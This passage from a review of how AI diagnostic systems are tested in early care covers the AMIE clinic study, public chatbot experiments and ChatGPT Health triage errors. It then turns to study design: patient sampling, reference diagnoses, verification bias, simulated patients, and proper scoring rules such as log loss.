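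That was not significantly better than GPT-4, fully trained physicians or residents. With so few cases, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Some of o1-preview's answers were also weak, and in about a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or less of the cannot-miss diagnoses. The paper did not find robust improvement over earlier models in this area. A strong score for finding the right diagnosis is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe at first contact.

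### An AI interview before the appointment

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system from Google, gathers the facts itself by interviewing patients in a text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital. The study appeared as a preprint and then in *The Lancet* in October 2026. A hundred patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 kept the appointment.

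AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that. Google had not trained either model specially for medicine. Instead, the software led the model through a fixed series of phases:

1. It asks for basic details and the patient's main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question according to the diagnoses it is considering and the facts it still lacks.
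3. It asks further questions to tell the leading diagnoses apart, then summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it.
4. It suggests possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.
5. It answers the patient's remaining questions and may revise its suggestions.

Throughout the conversation, AMIE keeps a working summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and an explicit list of missing information. Its interviews seem to have been thorough. Physicians who read the transcripts judged the questions about past illnesses inadequate in only two of the 98 cases, and those about medicines in one.

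AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis, or came very close, in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). One of its first three did so in 73 cases (about 75%), and one of its first seven in 88 (90%). A list of seven might be enough for a doctor who wants reminders of what to consider, but a patient would not know which entry to believe.

### How independent was the final diagnosis?

Three internists, who did not see AMIE's output, determined each patient's final diagnosis by reading the medical record eight weeks after the visit. But the doctors who wrote those records had received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before they met the patient. If a doctor adopted a wrong diagnosis from the list and no later test contradicted it, the study would count AMIE as right.

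This could have happened fairly often. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis did not rest on any diagnostic test. Doctors who had looked at AMIE's material before the visit completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of them they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

AMIE was somewhat more accurate on the 52 untested diagnoses than on the 46 that a test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant. It could have arisen because the list influenced the doctors or because the untested cases were easier. Accuracy was also high for the confirmed diagnoses, so influence on the doctors can't explain most of the result.

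Another weakness is that the two physicians who judged whether AMIE's suggestions matched the final diagnoses had also helped set those diagnoses and knew they were grading AMIE.

### AMIE and the clinic's doctors

The study also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors and nurse practitioners who saw the patients. Three physicians rated each pair without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the differential diagnosis or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

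The comparison did not clearly favor either side. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers also cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one to hide their source. AMIE usually wrote the longer list, so it avoided any penalty for naming too many conditions but lost credit for any correct diagnosis that was cut.

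Hiding the source from the raters only partly worked. They guessed it in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finding no difference among 98 patients also doesn't prove that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade AMIE's list of possible diagnoses after every turn of each interview. In interviews that ended with a correct diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in the other interviews, and only in these did it improve as the patient said more. AMIE became more confident in both groups, and its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

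The researchers compare this to premature closure, when a doctor settles on a diagnosis too soon. The pattern fits, but some of AMIE's lists may have stayed wrong simply because the condition can't be identified from a chat, however good the questions are. The rising confidence is more worrying, because a doctor who relied on it would trust the wrong lists as much as the right ones.

### Which patients talked to AMIE

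The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, and AMIE completed interviews with 100 patients. To qualify, they had to be existing patients of the clinic with English as their primary language, a single main complaint and a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had mental health complaints. Participants were fairly young, with 51% under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

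Most importantly, clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so AMIE never had to identify a real patient who should go to hospital immediately.

Even with this screening, patients did not always want to discuss the reason recorded for their appointment, whereas a vignette states the right complaint in its first line. Two people had to leave the study partway through the chat because of this mismatch. One had a concern involving pregnancy and the other had one involving mental health.

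A physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, since at that rate 100 conversations would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The supervisors also spoke up three times, once to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, which is part of safety-netting, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

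According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. Naming a cannot-miss diagnosis can therefore harm a patient who reads the list, even if a good doctor would have considered the same disease. Like their critics, the researchers said publicly that the evidence does not yet support using such a system on its own.

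### People using chatbots on their own

Most people who consult a chatbot about a symptom have no physician watching. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment closer to this situation, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

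Three groups used a chatbot running on one of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

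The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a human in between. The table compares those results with what the models wrote in their conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
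| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of answers and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action, but had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models lost some accuracy because participants did not give them all the facts. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. A doctor would normally ask for the missing information.

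On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 points. The drop from there to the participants' final answers was larger, at least 34 points. So in many cases the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and the participant did not use it.

The chatbot's suggestions were partly responsible for that. It suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. They had no medical training, so they had little besides the chatbot's explanation to help them choose.

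Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent the chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder or describe it better. But a real patient might also leave out more, because the scenario gave participants the relevant facts in writing. Newer chatbots may conduct better interviews, so these numbers may not reflect current performance.

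Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other language models simulating the participants. The simulated users got better results than the human ones, and their scores were only weakly related to the humans' scores. This is another reason to be careful with results from simulated interviews, such as those in CRAFT-MD and SDBench.

### Judging how urgent a problem is

At first contact, deciding how soon someone needs care can matter more than naming the disease. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026 (NDTV, 2026). In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a *Nature Medicine* study of its advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

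Researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 clinician-written vignettes in 16 variations each, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had independently assigned every case to one of four levels: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels. But it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent.

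The errors went in opposite directions partly because emergencies are at the top of the scale and can only be rated too low, while non-urgent cases are at the bottom and can only be rated too high. A tool that chose a middle level whenever it was unsure would produce this pattern. Choosing a middle level is dangerous for a patient who needs an ambulance, even if it might look like reasonable caution.

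The relative number of each kind of error depends on who uses the tool. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 10 have an emergency and 700 have a non-urgent problem. At the study's error rates, the chatbot would underrate about five of the emergencies and overrate 455 of the non-urgent problems. The five people could die, and many of the 455 might take appointments that others need. The error rates come from written cases and may not hold for real users.

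ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke but struggled when the danger was less obvious, Ramaswamy says in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to get assessed within 24 to 48 hours. Handler and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own tests.

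Clinicians supplied the vignettes, so missing facts can't explain these errors as they can in the experiment with the public. Llama 3 showed a similar weakness when working alone, naming a relevant condition in 99.2% of its answers but choosing the right course of action in only 48.8%. Knowing what a patient might have and judging how quickly to act are evidently separate abilities.

### Why the results differ so much

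The studies answer different questions, although all of them concern the start of a case.

| Study | Who supplied the facts | Whose cases they were | What the score counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 at triage | Nurses | Emergency patients whom the hospital admitted | Right diagnosis in a list of up to five | 67% |
| AMIE | Patients, in answer to AMIE's questions | Clinic patients with one complaint and no emergency | Right diagnosis in a list of up to seven | 90% |
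| Chatbots used by the public | Participants working from a scenario | Ten written scenarios | Relevant condition in the participant's own answer | Under 34.5% |
| ChatGPT Health | Clinicians | 60 written cases at four levels of urgency | Right level of urgency | 52% of emergencies rated too low |

The gap between AMIE's 90% and the public's 34.5% shrinks considerably if both are scored the same way. AMIE got credit for what it wrote, whether or not the patient understood or believed it. By that standard, the chatbots in the British experiment scored 66–73%. Nobody measured what AMIE's patients would have concluded without a doctor's help, so they too may have been right less often than the chatbot.

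The remaining difference could have several causes. AMIE used newer models, and its software made it look for missing facts before giving an opinion, while the British participants had to lead the conversation themselves. AMIE's patients described their own symptoms and knew a doctor would read the chat. The standards for a correct answer also differed, since a scenario could have several relevant conditions but a clinic patient had one final diagnosis. The studies can't show how much each contributed.

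Another reason the emergency result is compatible with the poor results for urgency is that every patient in the emergency sample was admitted to hospital, so o1 did not have to decide whether to send anyone home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and that their experiment did not test these decisions. A model could list diagnoses very well for admitted patients and still reassure someone at home who should have come in.

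The results suggest that the strongest models diagnose early cases well when one professional supplies the facts and another reads the answer. The results are much less reassuring when an untrained person has to do both. The studies tested models at least several months older than those of December 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed this gap.

### From a better diagnosis to better care

A model's diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. A 2024 randomised trial with 50 generalist physicians showed that doctors may benefit little from a model's ability. The doctors worked through six written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. They earned credit for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps.

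Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' work, even though it scored higher than they did when used alone. This resembles what happened to the British participants, except that the doctors had the medical training to judge the suggestions.

The trial is limited as evidence about early diagnosis because its cases included examination findings and test results, so they began well after first contact. It also used only six cases. The researchers later gave the same cases to o1-preview, which scored 97%, but even its 20-point lead over the unaided doctors fell just short of statistical significance.

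Doctors seem to have gained more from GPT-4 in a later study of decisions about treatment and follow-up. On five cases based on real patients, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, and those without it 34%. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, about the same as the doctors who used it. The newer o1-preview scored 89%, but no doctors used it in this comparison. A much better model might help doctors much more, or they might ignore its best advice, as the doctors in the 2024 trial apparently did with GPT-4's.

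How the advice reaches the doctor may also matter. The doctor gets AMIE's list before the appointment without asking for it, so it could help the way the early list of diagnoses did in Kostopoulou's trial. Clinicians who had looked at AMIE's material completed 44 surveys and called it helpful for preparing in 75% of them. In interviews, some said they could spend the visit checking the patient's story instead of collecting it.

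That might give doctors time for better questions, or it might lead them to skip questions that AMIE seemed to have covered. Some of the physicians who supervised the chats warned about this kind of anchoring, and the patient-simulator trial described earlier suggests the risk is real.

Schaekermann (2026) presented the AMIE results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, but the study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether the interview improved relationships, prevented missed diagnoses or led to unnecessary tests. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that such tools need larger, independent comparisons with current care, including whether patients end up healthier, before the health service adopts them.

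## Which patients and which correct answers should a test use?

Most of the studies so far leave out patients who matter for early diagnosis. Journal cases always contain a disease to find, the Boston emergency sample included only admitted patients, and clinic staff had ruled out an emergency for everyone who talked to AMIE. A better test would include everyone who seeks care at a given site for a given complaint, and track their outcomes.

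### Sampling by complaint

*Heartburn or angina?* (Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which 74 family doctors in the German state of Hesse each had 12 weeks to recruit every patient aged 35 or over with chest pain, whatever the doctor thought the cause was. The researchers visited the practices every four weeks and searched their records at random for patients the doctors had missed. Without such checks, doctors might recruit mainly the clear or interesting cases.

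Pain from the chest wall was the most common cause, in 46.6% of the patients. Only 11.1% had stable heart disease. If the researchers had started from a list of heart patients, they could not have measured false alarms among everyone else.

A cough study would include every adult with a cough lasting, say, three weeks or more, including those who recover without anyone finding the cause of the cough. If a model recommends a needless scan for such a patient, the results should show it.

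Where to recruit patients depends on who will use the model. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symptom checkers* that people in a doctor's waiting room have already decided that they need care, whereas someone who asks an app at home has not. They recommend recruiting people in advance and having them record every episode of symptoms, including those that never lead to a visit. Two thirds of the earlier studies they examined used vignettes. Only two recruited from the general population without limiting the range of complaints, and each checked the diagnosis or the need for care in fewer than 200 people.

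### Rare diseases need many patients

If 0.4% of patients with a cough have lung cancer, researchers must recruit 10,000 patients to include 40 with the disease. Even 40 gives only an imprecise estimate of a model's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects. If the model recommends an urgent X-ray for 36 of the 40, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The practices in Hesse approached 1,355 patients with chest pain, and at that rate they would have needed about 20 months to reach 10,000.

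Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculate a larger number for apps that people use at home. They assume that 0.5% of the problems people enter are acute and life-threatening. To estimate how often an app recognises these problems, with a margin of about five percentage points, they need 310 such episodes, and therefore 62,000 episodes overall (310 / 0.005). These would test only the app's advice on how soon to seek care. Testing its list of diagnoses would take many more.

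Researchers still have to recruit and follow up all these people, but they don't have to run the most expensive parts of the test on everyone. A model can read 10,000 written cases cheaply, but paying doctors to diagnose the same cases, or to grade the answers, is expensive. Researchers can instead use all the serious cases and a random sample of the rest, then give each sampled patient extra weight. The weight is 1 divided by the sampling fraction, the share of those patients who were sampled. In this invented example, the fraction is 498 / 9,960, or one in 20.

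| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recruited | 40 | 9,960 |
| Patients used in the test | 40 | 498 |
| Weight of each patient | 1 | 20 |
| Model recommends an urgent X-ray | 36 | 50 |
| The same, after weighting | 36 | 1,000 |

Without weights, 36 of the 86 patients the model sends for an urgent X-ray have cancer, or 42%. With weights, the proportion is 36 of 1,036, or 3.5%, which is what a clinic would see. The doctors have to diagnose only 538 cases.

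Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) checked this method in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, using 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. In the full group, 30% of those with an abnormal blood test had a clot. Samples with equal numbers of patients with and without clots also gave 30% after weighting, but would have given about 60% without it.

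Weights also matter when a test checks the probabilities a program gives. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues tested a program that predicts breast cancer risk in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024). The full group had 1.69 times as many cancers as the program predicted. In samples that overrepresented cancers, the ratio of actual to predicted cancers was 18.38 before weighting and 1.68 after weighting.

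The method has limits. Each of the 50 false alarms in the example stands for 20 patients, so a few more or fewer would change the result noticeably. Researchers also need to know the sampling fraction. They can't reweight the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases to resemble a family practice, because nobody knows how many ordinary patients each published case stands for. And researchers can't select patients by diagnosis if a model has to interview them live, because nobody knows yet which of them have cancer.

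### Deciding what the patient had

Many complaints in family practice have no single decisive test, so researchers wait to see how they develop. In Hesse, researchers phoned patients after six weeks and again after six months. A cardiologist, a family doctor and a member of the research staff then reviewed each case and decided on the cause. The protocol for a Dutch trial, *Blood test ordering for unexplained complaints in general practice*, allows 12 months. Two researchers choose a diagnosis separately, discuss any differences, and leave the cases they can't agree on to an expert panel.

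The right length of follow-up depends on the disease. Eight weeks, as in the AMIE study, may be enough for an infection but is short for cancer. Doctors diagnosed 154 lung cancers within two years of the Leeds X-rays, 40 of them in the second year. Longer follow-up also includes diseases that began after the visit, so the panel has to judge whether a late diagnosis could explain the original complaint. Practice varies even for a single complaint. *Coronary heart disease in primary care* lists six chest pain studies with about 4,000 patients in total. All six had a waiting period before the final diagnosis, but they differed in how long it lasted and who made the diagnosis.

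Panels also make mistakes. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) recommends what studies should report about panels. In a test of a model, panel members should decide separately before discussing the case, without seeing the model's answers, and the study should publish how often they agreed.

The panel also needs an "unresolved" option. Bösner and colleagues excluded 34 patients from their analysis because follow-up information was missing, incomplete or ambiguous. That was under 3% of the patients, but the same share of 10,000 people with a cough would be about 270. If ten of the 40 cancers were among them, the test would lose a quarter of its most important cases. It is better to keep these patients and show how much the results change under different assumptions about what they had. A cough that cleared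 up for good need not be marked unresolved, because the panel can say with some confidence that it was harmless even if nobody knows the cause.

### Verification bias and incorporation bias

Verification bias arises when the result under study influences which patients get the decisive test. Suppose a model flags cancer in 20 of the 40 patients who have it, and only flagged patients get a scan. The scans find 20 cancers, all of which the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 50%.

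*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes heart disease data in which only 97 of 6,745 patients with a negative first test also had the decisive one. Statistical corrections work badly when the data contain few missed cases. The paper suggests giving the decisive test to a random sample of patients with negative results, although some of them would then have a procedure they didn't need. Studies that include AI have the same problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of research on thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most frequent bias, because usually only the lumps that surgeons removed had a confirmed diagnosis.

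Following up everyone avoids most of this, but it can introduce a milder form of the problem if some patients get a test and others get only follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of clots in the lung in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. Of these, 57 had the decisive X-ray of the blood vessels and 74 had only follow-up. A small clot that dissolved by itself would count as a clot in the first group but not in the second.

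Incorporation bias arises when the system being tested influences the reference diagnosis. Bösner and colleagues acknowledge some of this bias in their study, where the panel that set the reference diagnoses saw what the family doctor had first suspected. Using those diagnoses to measure the family doctors' accuracy would probably overestimate it. AMIE's measured accuracy has the same weakness, because the treating doctors received its list before they saw the patient.

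One remedy is to seal the model's answers until the panel has decided, but let a supervisor open them in an emergency. Another is to show the answers to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and measure the model's accuracy only on the other half's patients.

### Where the facts come from

A test can supply the facts about a patient in four main ways.

| Source of the facts | What it can show | Main weakness |
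|---|---|---|
| Replayed records | Diagnosis from facts that staff collected, for thousands of real patients | No answer to a question that nobody asked at the time |
| Patients simulated by a model | How a model interviews, cheaply and repeatedly | Invented or volunteered facts |
| Trained actors | How a model interviews people, including in staged emergencies | No real disease, and a script that covers only some questions |
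| Supervised real patients | How people describe symptoms they really have | Few patients, and usually no emergencies |

*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers on language software for emergency departments. Of these, 24 used old records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and only one collected data alongside live care.

A record contains only what a clinician chose to collect. If nobody asked the man with the cough whether he smokes, a model that asks gets no answer and no credit. Another problem is that someone who already knew the diagnosis may have written the text. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much this could matter in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They gave four small open models from 2024 three versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

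- From the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, the models were right 25.4% of the time.
- From a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, which a language model had written from later notes, they were right 39.7% of the time.
- From the history in the hospital's discharge summary, they were right 45.3% of the time.

Deleting the names of diseases did not shrink the gap. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools) in a patient with bleeding in the gut, still pointed to the answer. But hindsight may explain only part of the gap. The database doesn't record what patients said on arrival, so the later texts also include symptoms that a doctor could have learned at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues also tested six models that could order tests, and the later texts raised the models' scores but barely changed their ranking. Benchmarks that use later texts may therefore be useful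 for comparing models, even if they exaggerate how often a model would be right.

Simulators can fill in what a record lacks, as the gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark does with test results. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated laboratory results did not give away the diagnosis, which is a worry when the simulator knows it. They found that results from gatekeepers of this kind instead carried too little information about the diagnosis, only 16–62% as much as real results.

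### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

Simulated patients sometimes make things up or say too much. In an interview from *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although its profile listed no alcohol use. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and a lack of variety as the most common problems. Physicians who reviewed conversations for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) noticed simulated patients suggesting their own diagnosis, such as a link to an earlier blood clot.

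Some benchmarks check the simulated patient's replies against the case file. *TeleMedBench* (2026) simulates online consultations with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the patient, and counts a reply as accurate if it states something the file covers and doesn't contradict the file. This check would probably miss an invented symptom that the file doesn't mention, and it can't show whether a real patient would have volunteered the same facts.

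Comparisons between simulated patients and people give mixed results. In a blinded experiment described in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, 20 medical students chatted with both simulated patients and trained volunteers playing the same roles. They rated the software slightly higher for keeping to the script (4.32 against 4.08). But the volunteers were also following a script, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the software resembles real patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) also uses actors' conversations as its standard, because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain.

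The British experiment with chatbots gives a better check. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the real participants. The simulated users were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten of them chose the right course of action or none did. The simulated users' average score for naming conditions in a scenario did not predict the real participants' score.

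Part of the reason may be that simulated patients are too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on non-medical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, which made AI systems look more successful than they were with people. When *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients less clear, the score of the medical model Meditron-70B fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Both models are old, and judging how much vagueness is realistic requires data from real patients.

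### Actors and real patients

Trained actors give every doctor or model the same case, and they can safely play someone having a heart attack. They can also visit a clinic unannounced, so the doctor behaves as usual. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared such visits in seven Chinese provinces with a computer test of the same clinicians on the same conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the scores was only 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. Only 146 of the 720 visits had a matching computer test, but the result suggests that doctors' scores on simulated cases may be a poor guide to what they do in their own clinics.

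Written cases can still be better than records for this purpose. *Vignette Research Methodology* cites research by Peabody and colleagues in which quality-of-care scores from vignettes were closer than scores from patients' charts to those recorded by actors posing as patients.

Researchers have tested versions of AMIE with both actors and real patients. In the earlier studies with actors, it matched family doctors and beat them in some respects. With real patients, it did somewhat less well against clinicians in Boston. Those clinicians had more information than AMIE did, so we can't attribute the whole difference to real patients being harder.

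Real patients are also slow to recruit. Brodeur and colleagues had to raise the payment from $25 to $50 partway through the AMIE study, and still needed about eight months for 100 conversations. At that pace, one clinic would need more than 60 years to reach 10,000. Researchers would do better to use real patients to check the cheaper methods. For example, a model could interview 200 patients and then interview simulated versions of the same people. If it got much more information from the simulations, researchers could use the difference to judge how much to distrust them.

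### New cases and a fair comparison with doctors

The cases must also be new to the models, because a model may have memorized published ones. Bean and colleagues had doctors write new scenarios for this reason. Recruiting patients solves the problem without extra work. All the patients in the AMIE study came to the clinic after January 2025, when the underlying model's training data ended. Researchers should then keep the cases private and replace them regularly.

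A model's score means little without knowing how doctors would do on the same patients. One group of doctors should see the same facts as the model, answer the same question in the same format, and have the same chance to ask for more information. A second group should work as they normally would, with references and colleagues, because the model would have to improve on normal practice. Access to references can change the comparison, since doctors did much better on Microsoft's difficult cases when they could use them.

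Studies often leave out these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 reported a comparison with people, but only one stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, researchers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. The same list would suit tests of medical AI.

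In two recent psychiatric studies, people and models conducted the same interviews. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 14 medical trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best of the specialised medical models, on objective measures of clinical skill, and eight experts scored 37 points higher. Yet the best models received higher ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigour. In the psychiatric intake study, clinicians left 50% of the assessment fields unclear or unaddressed after the interview, and the model left 22%. The researchers think the model had a lower threshold for giving a definite answer. It may also have obtained more information, since every message it sent contained a question.

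The main new reporting guideline for diagnostic studies of AI is STARD-AI, published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Its checklist includes what the system is for and where it fits into the clinic's work. The AMIE study followed TRIPOD-LLM, a similar guideline for language models. Such guidelines make a study's weaknesses easier to see, but they don't add the patients it left out.

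Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues admit that a valid study of symptom checkers would be very expensive, and that a funder might reasonably doubt whether it is worthwhile for apps that send up to 86% of their users to a doctor. A study of one complaint in family practice, on the scale of the Hesse study, would be a cheaper start. With about 1,200 patients with a cough, it could measure fairly precisely how often a model raises false alarms, but it would probably include only about five lung cancers, too few to measure how often the model misses them.

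## What should a test of early diagnosis score?

Even with the right patients and sound reference diagnoses, a test can miss dangerous errors if it scores only the diagnosis a model ranks first. Suppose 1,000 adults see a family doctor about a cough, and 4 of them have lung cancer. Three models rank infection first for every patient, so they have the same top-one accuracy, which is how often the first-ranked diagnosis is right. But the first model gives every patient a 0.4% chance of cancer, the second gives 0.01% and the third gives 25%. A doctor who trusted the second model might stop thinking about cancer, and one who trusted the third would send all 1,000 patients for urgent tests.

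The table lists six proposed measures that would catch such errors. Some parts are established practice and others are new, and nobody seems to have tried all six together.

| Measure | Failure it detects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probability score for the differential at every stage | Wrong base rates, too much or too little confidence | Established in forecasting, rare in medical benchmarks |
| Harm-weighted coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses | Overlooking a dangerous disease | Rubrics exist, but this formula is new |
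| Value of questions and tests per unit of cost | Asking too little or testing too much | Established in decision analysis, new as a score for models |
| Revision after new evidence | Clinging to a diagnosis or overreacting | Established as an exam for doctors, but this formula is new |
| Premature commitment and needless deferral | Answering too soon or too late | Proposed in 2026 benchmarks |
| Safety of the next step, including safety-netting | Dangerous advice, even with a good diagnosis | Proposed in recent benchmarks, with a new check on safety-netting |

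### A score for probabilities

Log loss is a standard score for a stated probability. For each patient it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

For the first model, each of the 4 patients with cancer adds −ln 0.004, or 5.52. Each of the other 996 adds −ln 0.996, or 0.004. The total is 4 × 5.52 + 996 × 0.004, or about 26. The second model's total is about 37, nearly all of it from the 4 cancers it had almost ruled out. The third model's total is about 292, nearly all of it from overestimating the risk for the 996 people without cancer.

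Log loss also encourages honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call scoring rules with this property strictly proper in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how these rules became a principled way to judge forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

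Scores that look reasonable can lack this property. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of 211 cases in which a model requests scans of the nervous system one at a time and gives probabilities for four diagnoses after each step. Its confidence score adds up the probabilities on acceptable diagnoses and subtracts those on the rest. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance of infection and a 30% chance of reflux, and only the true disease counts as acceptable. Reporting those probabilities gives it an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 100% for infection gives it 0.40. The benchmark also accepts some alternatives to the true disease, which reduces the problem in practice, but a developer could still raise a model's score by making it overconfident.

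The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. In the cough example, the three models score 3.98, 4.00 and 64.5. The Brier score barely separates the first two, so log loss is more useful for rare diseases.

A model should give probabilities at every stage, such as after the complaint, the history and the first tests. The options should include "something else" and "cleared up without a diagnosis", since many visits end that way. The test also needs a lowest allowed probability, because a model that gave 0% to the true disease would otherwise have an infinite loss. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one such miss would add 34.5 to the total, more than the first model's loss on all 1,000 patients. With a floor of 0.01%, it would add only 9.2.

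Models should state these probabilities. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) instead measured how predictable the name of each diagnosis was to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, given the case. They rescored lists that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 published cases. The name of the correct diagnosis was usually more predictable than the average wrong one, but not reliably more than the most predictable wrong one. The AUROC was 0.666, where 0.5 is chance.

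### Better than the base rate?

None of the three models in the cough example distinguishes one patient from another. The first only knows the base rate, which makes it a useful reference. Weather forecasters use a skill score of this kind, and for log loss it is

skill = 1 − (model's log loss) / (log loss of always giving the base rate)

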